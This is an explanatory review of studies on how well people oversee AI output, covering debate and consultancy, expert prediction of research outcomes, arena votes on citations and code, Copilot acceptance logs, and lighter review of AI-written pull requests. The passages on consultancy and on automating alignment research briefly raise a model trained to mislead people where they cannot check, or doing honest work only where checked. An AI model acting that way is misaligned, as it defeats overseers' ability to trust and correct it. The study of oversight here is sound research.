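Both experiments compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time, but people rarely consult an AI that unreliable. Rahman's figures give a rough idea of how well judges would do with a more reliable adviser. Judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79%, above the 70% they reached with debate. Judges would do equally well with either method if the adviser were right about 70% of the time.

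Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any form of assistance with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it selects as correct. In their preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read a case for each answer scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

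Their main experiment gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

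People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants, who each did about 16 hours of research, scored no better on average than someone who copied every answer. Experts later reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

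Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs. Several participants wrote that they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, though. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of the adviser's mistakes and never raises a false alarm. Someone who searches and finds nothing should raise their confidence from 75% to about 81%, including when the search missed a mistake. Participants became less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research helped them somewhat to distinguish the two. The experiment can't show how much of the rest of the increase came from bias and how much from the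 difficulty of surgery and law for people without training.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), says the team knew of no public test in which any such method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiments by Rahman and by Carro don't count as such tests, because their single advisers argued for assigned answers.

Testing advisers that are often wrong is still useful, because an overseer who copies a model that is right 99% of the time gets an excellent average score but catches none of its mistakes. That may be acceptable for trivia, where mistakes are scattered and do little harm. But it would be dangerous if the model were wrong on the few questions that matter most, or if training had taught it to mislead people where they can't check. The average score would barely change in either case, so researchers also need to report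 how often people reject the adviser's wrong answers.

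## Research ideas judged first and tested afterwards

Fully checking a research idea means doing the research, whereas an expert can look up the answer to a surgery question. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out ideas in AI research. Each idea took an average of 103 hours and cost about $2,700 in pay alone. At that rate, testing a hundred ideas would cost about $270,000 and take more than 10,000 hours, so a laboratory has to reject most of its ideas before testing them.

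### Forty-five pairs of ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how well experts can judge research ideas before seeing the results. (Jiaxin Wen also led the disputed RLHF experiment, which is a separate study.) Each test item described a research goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and two methods of reaching it. The expert had to predict which method had scored better on more benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores).

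Both methods in a pair came from the same published paper, and the paper's results determined the gold label. A language model wrote descriptions of the methods that left out the results. Students then checked the items against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

The 25 experts worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Wen and colleagues assigned five of them to each of five topics, and 68% had published on their topic. The experts judged 45 pairs, averaging 9.1 minutes per judgement. The researchers compared them with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that the researchers had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a tool that finds and summarises related papers.

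| Who predicted | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, about what coin tosses would achieve. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 63%, so experts of this kind could be worse than chance or moderately good. The model was right on seven more pairs, with an interval from 50% to 77%. If the model and the experts made their mistakes independently, a gap of seven or more pairs would occur by chance roughly a fifth of the time.

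The researchers picked the best experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs that produced the 60% figure, so luck inflates it. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing a coin, the most accurate of them would be right about 69% of the time on average. The experts partly shared their opinions, which lowers this benchmark somewhat, but 60% is still no evidence that a few of them have real skill.

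Individual experts sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the 75.8% agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with it 69% of the time on average. The experts agreed more than that, so they seem to have shared some view of what makes an idea promising, though it didn't help them judge these pairs.

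The pairs may have been unusually hard, so experts might do better on ordinary ones. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset in their introduction, but when describing their method they say only that they sampled 6 to 12 pairs per topic. The trained model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs and 64.4% of these, which is consistent with the subset being harder.

Experts might also do better on a raw batch of proposals. Every idea in the test had seemed good enough for someone to carry out and for a conference to publish. A hundred machine-written ideas would presumably include many that an expert could dismiss in a minute, and the test didn't measure how well experts spot those.

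The experts' errors were understandable, since fully checking one pair could have taken them 200 hours. But the model was right on 77% of the full set, so the descriptions did hold useful information about the outcomes. A chooser with better judgement could therefore have avoided at least some of the loss without running more experiments.

### Impressive mathematics

Wen and colleagues suspected that experts give too much credit to ideas with complicated mathematics. To test this, they examined the pairs in which the more mathematical idea had lost. Experts often chose the wrong idea in these pairs, but the model did not show the same pattern of errors.

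Mathematics is an easy cue to use when judging research ideas, because a reader can see it without running an experiment. Suppose an expert picks the more mathematical idea 70% of the time, whatever its merits. He will be right on 70% of the pairs in which the more mathematical idea did better in testing and on 30% of the pairs in which it did worse. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, he will be right 50% of the time overall, the same as someone with no preference.

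Anyone who favours mathematical ideas will do badly on pairs where the more mathematical idea lost, so those pairs alone cannot show that the preference is harmful. If mathematical ideas usually win, favouring them is sensible. Wen and colleagues report that the model was right on 79.7% of pairs in which the more mathematical idea won and 73.8% of the others, so it too leaned slightly towards mathematical ideas.

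They also gave the model 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, each between a new idea and an existing method. It predicted 21 of them correctly (63.6%). This is the most realistic of their tests, since neither the model nor its search tool could have come across the results. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%.

### What 103 hours of work changed

Those unpublished projects came from Si and colleagues' study, which measured how opinions of an idea change after someone tries it. In an earlier study, human experts and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote research proposals, and reviewers scored them from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI, to 43 researchers. The researchers had three months to carry out the experiments and write a four-page paper.

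The researchers could change experimental details, such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects on similar forms. Each project had four or five reviews, which took 52.5 minutes on average.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
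| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, effectiveness scores fell by almost two points for the AI's ideas and hardly at all for the human ideas. A laboratory that had funded ideas by their early scores would have favoured the AI's proposals without getting better results.

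The final scores don't establish that the human ideas were better. When Si and colleagues treat each idea as one data point, the difference in final effectiveness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The difference is significant only if they count each review separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general.

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, a difference that is significant even with one data point per idea (p = 0.003). The AI ideas led by 1.17 points before testing and trailed by 0.66 points afterwards. Their larger drop is good evidence that early reviews overrated AI ideas relative to human ones.

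Si and colleagues say that comparing each idea with its own earlier score filters out differences in quality between ideas. It can't have filtered out much, because the early scores were such poor predictors of the later ones. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 for AI ideas and 0.21 for human ideas, so the AI proposals that reviewers found more exciting at first tended to get lower excitement scores after testing.

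With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Each score also averages only a few opinions, and that noise hides part of any real relationship. But if 0.17 is right, the earlier formula for choosing by an easily checked cue implies that an overseer who funds the highest-scoring of ten ideas will, on average, get one only 0.26 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of the ten.

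### Why the reviewers changed their minds

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a project would deserve publication if the experiments showed significant improvements, which leaves open whether they would, and the laboratory needs to know that. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and many noticed problems that are easy to miss in a proposal, such as weak comparisons or a method that uses too much computing.

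An AI can also propose work that it will not have to do. One AI proposal, for Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, included a study with native speakers and cultural experts. A reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the speakers with a language model to save money and time, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges.

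Six of the 24 AI ideas had a planned human evaluation removed in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Excluding these six did not change the main results, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the drop.

The final scores are better informed than the early ones, but they are still opinions, and they partly reflect how well each researcher carried out the idea. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, which take less time and money to test than most research ideas. People might judge ideas in slower fields better or worse than these.

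### Predicting results in other sciences

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave 171 neuroscience experts BrainBench, a test built from recent journal abstracts. They paired each abstract with a version they had written, which had the same background and methods but substantially different results. The experts picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among the fifth of answers for which they claimed the most expertise, 66.2% were right.

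The language models averaged 81.4%. They picked whichever version's text they could predict better. They did much worse when given only the altered sentences, which suggests that they also used the background and methods. How hard an abstract was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for the models (0.15), so a person and a model working together might catch some of each other's mistakes.

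Wen and colleagues consider this an easy task because even a small language model trained for it scores above 80%. It was not easy for people, who had the same two texts and chose wrongly more than a third of the time. The task also differs from choosing what to fund, because the experts were recognising the result of a study somebody had already designed, and the wrong option was a result the researchers had made up.

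People do seem to know when they can predict a result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and 15 language models about 405 tasks from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some tasks were multiple choice, and others required a number or a written prediction. Experts were right about 20% of the time and the models between 14% and 26%.

The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

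A laboratory could use such ratings to decide which experiments to pay for, trusting an expert's prediction when the outcome looks predictable and running the experiment when it doesn't. The saving would be limited, because the top group can have held at most a fifth of the expert judgements, given an accuracy of 80% in that group, at least 5% in every other group and 20% overall. The experiments an overseer most needs to choose among may well be outside the top group.

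### Models that pick which idea to test

If experts cannot screen ideas reliably, developers may give the job to a model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. They asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as right only if the model picked the winner both times. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%.

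The table shows their most accurate small model on NLP ideas next to GPT-5, which had no special training:

| Test pairs | Small trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| NLP, small difference in results | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| NLP, medium difference | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| NLP, large difference | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| NLP, all pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Other fields | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The small model was more accurate when one idea had clearly beaten the other, as expected of a judge with some grasp of quality, but GPT-5 was not more accurate on those pairs. Outside NLP, the small model lost its advantage, and no other version that Mule and colleagues trained got above 50%.

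Another version was right on 67.5% of the pairs in Wen and colleagues' test set, the best result there for any of the small models. But the reasons it generated were often superficial. They sometimes cited an idea's being more recent, even when neither description gave a date. A laboratory could use such a model to rank ideas, but its reasons would do little to help an overseer decide whether to believe the ranking. *Predictive Credit* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring how much an AI agent's explanation improves forecasts of an experiment's numerical result.

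A forecast can be useful without being very accurate if a wrong one wastes only a single run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a model that predicts which of the agent's candidate solutions to a machine-learning problem is most promising. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing.

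With either version, the agent needed about 15 hours to reach the level it otherwise reached in 24. The pilots resemble the remote interviews in Aouad's model of search, since both reveal part of a candidate's value with a fraction of the effort of a full evaluation. Pilots work well in machine learning, where the result of a short run often helps predict the result of a long one. There is no equally good short test of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years.

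### Judges who had already done the research

People can judge research much better when they know the question thoroughly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to grade an AI agent's attempt at their own research question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles what a model expects. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

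The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their verdicts. They found the choice of data poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents were also poor judges of their own ideas. Both authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to ones they had considered themselves. The agents then discarded the most ambitious hypotheses after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of budget doesn't explain why they tested so little.

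AI reviewers were better at finding flaws in the papers than the agents were at fixing them. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished text never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its criticisms overlapped with the authors'. But it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and it usually gave a "weak reject" to work the authors rejected outright. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

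Kirgis and colleagues think this may show a gap between generating and verifying, in which AI systems can recognise good research before they can produce it. They also point out that their evidence is weak because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning.

The human verdicts have limits too. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study covers only two questions. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is close. A second run of one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

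The authors judged so well because they had spent months answering the same question. Delegating research saves an overseer no work if she has to do it herself before she can judge the result.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Plans to have AI systems do alignment research depend on this question. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, makes a similar case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), with examples ranging from games and consumer products to academic papers. If they are right, people can safely use research that they could not have produced.

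Si and colleagues' figures seem to support them. A finished project took 103 hours to produce and about four hours for all its reviewers to read. But a fast verdict is useful only if it is accurate, and scientists often disagree about finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

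Those figures are better than chance. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them, and three-quarters of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a rerun. Some of the agreement beyond chance may reflect a shared taste for a certain kind of paper rather than a judgment of quality.

Reviewers of a finished project also benefit from experiments that somebody else has already run. Before the experiments, reviewers in Si's study could hardly tell which ideas would succeed. Even if AI agents soon run the experiments and people only have to read the results, those people may still misjudge them. Kirgis's agents managed all the engineering but ran the wrong experiments, and a reader who didn't know the question well might have accepted their negative results.

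Computer science has a more formal version of the optimistic argument. Many puzzles, such as a large sudoku, are hard to solve but quick to check. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking is not always easier. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, a programmer can spend a minute hiding a security hole that a reviewer would need days to find.

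### Buying work one doesn't understand

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an engineer for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense, and the engineer can't make him understand. Wentworth's main argument is that this usually happens when customers hand over intellectual work they could not do themselves.

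Such a client may ask for the wrong thing, and he can't tell whether what he receives is any good. An honest expert may then waste effort on whatever the client believes he needs, while a less honest one can sell him something that only looks right. Wentworth argues that a more capable AI does not remove the problem, because the client's own understanding limits the result. Christiano's story of employees smarter than their employer centres on the same difficulty.

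People often buy things they don't understand. Patients benefit from surgeons without knowing any surgery. They can rely on a surgeon's record, professional exams and other doctors' opinions, none of which requires them to judge the operation.

In a 2022 post about air conditioners, Wentworth gave an example in which such safeguards fail. He noted that buyers gave high ratings to portable models with a single hose. These machines blow indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer feels the cold air but doesn't notice the leak. Christiano disputed how much cooling this wastes. The size of the loss matters because buyers who miss a small flaw still get most of what they paid for.

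Records and ratings also depend on someone eventually finding out what worked. A hospital can count how many patients survive, but if a method for aligning very capable AI systems has a flaw that appears only once those systems are in use, there may be no earlier failures to count. The reply from everyday expertise is therefore strongest for research whose results people can test soon and safely.

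### Different kinds of alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this difference in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Some research tries to improve a number, such as the share of attacks that a safety filter blocks, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Ordinary empirical research is harder to judge, because readers have to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, because there may be no experiment that can settle an argument about how a future AI would behave, and experts already disagree about much of the existing work.

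Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about empirical alignment research. Scientists in every field evaluate experiments imperfectly but well enough to make progress, and he sees no reason why alignment experiments should be much harder to evaluate. He suggests that people could automate this work first and use the results to learn when to trust AI systems on conceptual questions. Overseers can also examine how an AI was trained and how it reached its answer, rather than relying entirely on judging the answer itself.

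The studies of research ideas only partly support this view. Machine learning is about as easy to test as any science, yet reviewers still overrated untested AI ideas. They judged better once they had results to read, and the authors in Kirgis's study had no trouble recognising bad empirical work. None of these studies tested whether experts can tell a sound alignment argument from a subtly wrong one.

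Moving from checkable questions to uncheckable ones is also risky. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained on NLP ideas was much less accurate in other fields. They could measure this because those fields also had leaderboards. An overseer would have no such scores for conceptual questions, and a deceptive AI could do honest work where she could check it and mislead her elsewhere. Carlsmith treats such deception as a separate obstacle that better evaluation of research would not remove by itself.

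## Votes and usage records from deployed systems

Most of the people described so far knew they were in a study, and a researcher had picked their task. People who use AI products bring their own questions and choose among outputs for their own reasons, and the companies log many of those choices. The logs are far larger than any experiment but contain hardly any gold labels, so analysts have to infer from the choices themselves whether people chose well.

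### How analysts read a vote

Some of the largest public records come from arenas, websites like Chatbot Arena where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed AI models' answers to their own request. Analysts usually fit the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *β* and assumes that the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. To find out what else goes with winning, they add a term for a feature of the answers, such as length:

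P(model 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β₁* − *β₂* + *γz*))

Here *z* is the amount of the feature in the first answer minus the amount in the second, usually measured in standard deviations. The coefficient *γ* measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning votes. A computer finds the strengths and *γ* that make the recorded votes most probable.

If *γ* for length is 0.334 and two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer wins 58% of the time. With the same *γ*, a model that would normally win 70% of votes wins 77% when its answer is one unit longer and 63% when it is one unit shorter.

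Voters may have chosen well even if *γ* is positive, because longer answers may contain more of what they wanted. The strengths account for each model's average quality but not for how quality varies among its answers, so *γ* also includes the effect of any such variation that correlates with length.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A reader can count an answer's citations in a few seconds, but checking whether a citation supports the claim beside it means opening the source and finding the relevant passage. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of citations and their support for the claims relate to votes on AI models that search the web. Over seven weeks, their arena attracted 11,650 users in 136 countries and collected 12,652 votes. Each vote compared two answers, both with citations that voters could click.

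Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar arena, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The analysis covers 20,832 votes.

The table gives *γ* for each feature in the two arenas. The figure in brackets is the share of votes that an answer with one more unit of the feature would win against an answer from an equally strong model.

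| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Citations that don't | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer in Search Arena almost as much as supporting ones. In SciArena, unsupportive citations counted against it.

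The Search Arena result is less exact than it looks, because it relies on a language model's labels for only about 800 conversations. With a sample that small, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.14, so supporting citations might help a good deal more than irrelevant ones. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims of every kind, so voters may partly have been rewarding length. Among the irrelevant citations, Miroyan and colleagues found sources that were only loosely related and claims that differed slightly from the source. A voter could miss such a mismatch even after opening the page.

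Most voters had little reason to open the cited sources. Answers to simple factual questions cited 5.7 sources on average, so checking both answers would mean visiting about eleven pages for a vote that earned the voter nothing. Judging answers by their number of citations may be sensible for the voter but cause problems for a developer who trains on the votes.

The number of citations had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no clear effect on requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. This may be because people rely less on citations when they can try the advice, but an analysis may also need more sources.

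A separate test suggests that votes measured something other than factual accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues gave the models 500 short questions with known answers. The search version of GPT-4o mini got 91.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%, yet GPT-4o mini won 29% of its arena contests and Gemini won 67%. The gap was just as wide on requests for facts or summaries. Gemini's answers may have been better in ways the short questions didn't test. But anyone who used the votes to compare the models' accuracy on simple facts would have inferred a large difference, when their scores differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

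### More sources, fewer citations

The researchers' votes look different when the analysis separates citing many sources from citing the same ones repeatedly. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, leaving out ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations with a formula from information theory:

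diversity = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0, and an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. An answer that cites those eight papers twice each also scores 3.

One standard deviation more diversity in sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5 points. At a given level of diversity, extra citations are largely repeats, so voters seem to have liked a wide range of sources and disliked repeated ones. The original analysis of the same votes combined these two effects, which explains why it found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect.

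The same problem affects the finding about length. Longer answers did better in the original analysis, but the preference for length disappeared when Hou and colleagues also accounted for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. This unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. The researchers who voted had probably been rewarding, at least in part, what longer answers contained.

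In a second set of 169 votes by annotators with PhD-level training, citation diversity again had a positive effect (11.7 points) and the number of citations a negative one (−6.5). The annotators also marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. All 169 pairs compared the same two AI models, so these figures are rough. Unlike in SciArena, length had a large positive effect (21.4 points).

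Hou and colleagues then showed the SciArena pairs to four AI judges. The judges favoured diverse citations 5.2 to 7.5 points more strongly than people did, although they could not open the sources. Diversity can therefore also work as a cue that doesn't require checking the sources. The reanalysis did not measure whether the SciArena citations supported their claims, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding that researchers preferred correct ones.

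### Expertise, task or interface

Expertise probably explains why the two groups of voters differed. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know without opening it that it doesn't support the claim, so the check takes almost no effort. The SciArena voters were also fairly consistent. They made the same choice 94% of the time when they judged a pair again at least two weeks later, and a second expert agreed with them 82% of the time. In Search Arena, experts agreed with users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, though only the users knew what they wanted to find out.

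The tasks also differed. Someone who asks for a literature summary wants the references themselves, but someone choosing a laptop may want only the answer.

Differences in setup could explain much of why citation counts affected votes differently in SciArena and Search Arena. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages and abstracts from papers, so a higher citation count could not indicate a wider search. In Search Arena, each model did its own searching, and those set to retrieve more material also cited more sources, so a long reference list may have been a fair sign of a more thorough search. SciArena also removed bold text and bullet points, which left voters fewer superficial features to judge by.

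Some of the contrast may come from how the two teams sorted citations. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, while Miroyan's team separated them and found no clear effect for the contradicting ones. If researchers who vote object to contradicting citations but ignore irrelevant ones, the combined figure would still be negative.

Expertise seems the most likely reason that researchers penalised bad citations, but the two arenas differ in too many other ways to establish this. A better test would show the same pairs of answers to both kinds of voter and hide the sources from half of each group.

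### Voting after running the code

Voters can check code better than citations, because they can run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built BigCodeArena, which runs both models' programs and shows the results side by side. Voters could click through a web page or play a game that a model had written, and edit the code to see what changed. The arena showed nothing until both programs were ready, so that voters would not favour a model for being faster.

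One user asked two models for a photo gallery website. Both models' code looked reasonable, but only one program produced a working grid of images. Running the programs showed this faster than reading the code would have.

It is harder to say how much running the code improved people's votes overall, because the analysis has no comparison group that voted on the same programs without running them. Zhuo and colleagues tested AI judges with and without the results of running the code, and most matched the human votes better with the results. This is weak evidence that the results made the judges more accurate, because the human voters had seen them too.

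*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that voters split almost evenly between two models in 41% of comparisons in BigCodeArena and 17.6% in Chatbot Arena, where voters only read the answers. The paper concludes that code is still hard to judge even when people can run it, partly because they also care about readability, efficiency and ease of maintenance.

Another explanation is that the code arena's models were more alike. It had only ten, all leading models of the time. If two models write about equally good programs, even a perfect judge will find no clear winner across many requests. We therefore can't tell from the near-ties whether voters overlooked real differences.

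Running a program also lets voters judge it by its appearance. They can see at once that one website is prettier than another, but may not notice that the prettier one stores passwords insecurely. BigCodeArena let voters rate correctness, maintainability and appearance separately, but these ratings were optional and based on the same brief look.

### Suggestions that programmers accept

Programmers at work have to keep using the code they accept, unlike Arena visitors, who compare two answers and leave. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied logs from 535 programmers who used GitHub Copilot. The logs cover about 168,000 suggestions from an early version of the tool, which offered short completions as a person typed rather than whole pull requests.

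Every suggestion takes time to check, even if the programmer rejects it. Mozannar and colleagues worked out when showing one saves time overall. Copilot should stay silent if the chance that the programmer will accept is below

*P** = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Writing time is how long the programmer would need to write the code herself, and editing time is how long she would need to fix the suggestion after accepting it. If writing takes 40 seconds, editing takes 10, checking takes 6 and there is no wait, then *P**, the break-even chance of acceptance, is 6/(40 − 10), or 20%. A suggestion less likely than that to be accepted takes more time than it saves, on average.

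The formula is hard to use because checking time is hard to predict. The best model built from the logs explained only 13% of the variation, little better than always guessing the median. A pause in the log doesn't show whether the programmer was reading the suggestion or doing something else.

They therefore predicted instead whether programmers would accept a suggestion. On past data, their system could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which programmers had rejected. GitHub later put a simple version of this into Copilot. It spares overseers from checking suggestions they would almost certainly reject.

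However, programmers may reject a suggestion that has nothing wrong with it. In an earlier study, 21 programmers looked back over their work and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. A model given these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% for a model without them. So acceptance depended a good deal on what the programmer was doing, and she might accept code at one moment that she would reject at another.

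Acceptance is also a poor measure to optimise. When Mozannar and colleagues used the predicted chance of acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, this method could favour fragments over complete pieces of code, perhaps because a fragment is quicker to check and contains less to object to.

### What people do with chatbot answers

Chatbot logs give some idea of whether people take more care when more is at stake. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, an AI system at Anthropic sorted the conversations, and the researchers saw only group totals.

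| | Lowest stakes | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| User took the answer without changes | 21% | 13% |
| User reworked it substantially | 46% | 52% |
| Average length of conversation | 6.5 turns | 12.4 turns |

The direction of the difference fits rational inattention, in which people pay more attention when a mistake would do more harm. But users choose what to ask about, so the two columns differ in the type of work as well as the stakes. High-stakes conversations were most common in legal and financial matters, which may take longer to discuss regardless of who is asking or how careful they are.

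Reworking an answer is also different from checking it. A user can rewrite every sentence of a contract summary without noticing that it misstates a deadline. Another can copy a program unchanged, test it thoroughly on her own computer and never return to the chat. In the usage records, the first user would appear actively engaged and the second uncritical.

Shao and colleagues checked each type of AI label on only ten conversations from another dataset, revising the instructions until the AI's labels matched their own on all ten. This check doesn't show how accurate the labels are on a quarter of a million new conversations.

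### Twice as many changes to review

Company records of code changes also show some of what happened after a choice was made. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the shared code. In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

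The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company reverted merged changes no more often than before, and fixes after merging stayed flat. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged also apparently barely changed, since counting only merged ones hardly altered the estimated gain.

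The revert rate doesn't show whether the lighter review did harm, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each row covers 1,000 pull requests.

| Situation | Faulty | Caught in review | Merged with a fault | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Better code, lighter review | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Same code, lighter review, faults noticed less | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

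All three rows have a revert rate of 1%. In the second, reviewers were right to spend less time because there were fewer faults to find. In the third, two and a half times as many faults got through, but the team noticed and reverted a smaller share. That could happen if nobody understood the new code well enough to trace a problem to it, or if developers repaired faults while doing other work. Some faults, such as security holes, may also stay hidden until long after a study ends.

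Even if the share of pull requests that need reverting truly stays at 1%, a company that merges twice as many will have twice as many reverts, and its customers will encounter more failures each month.

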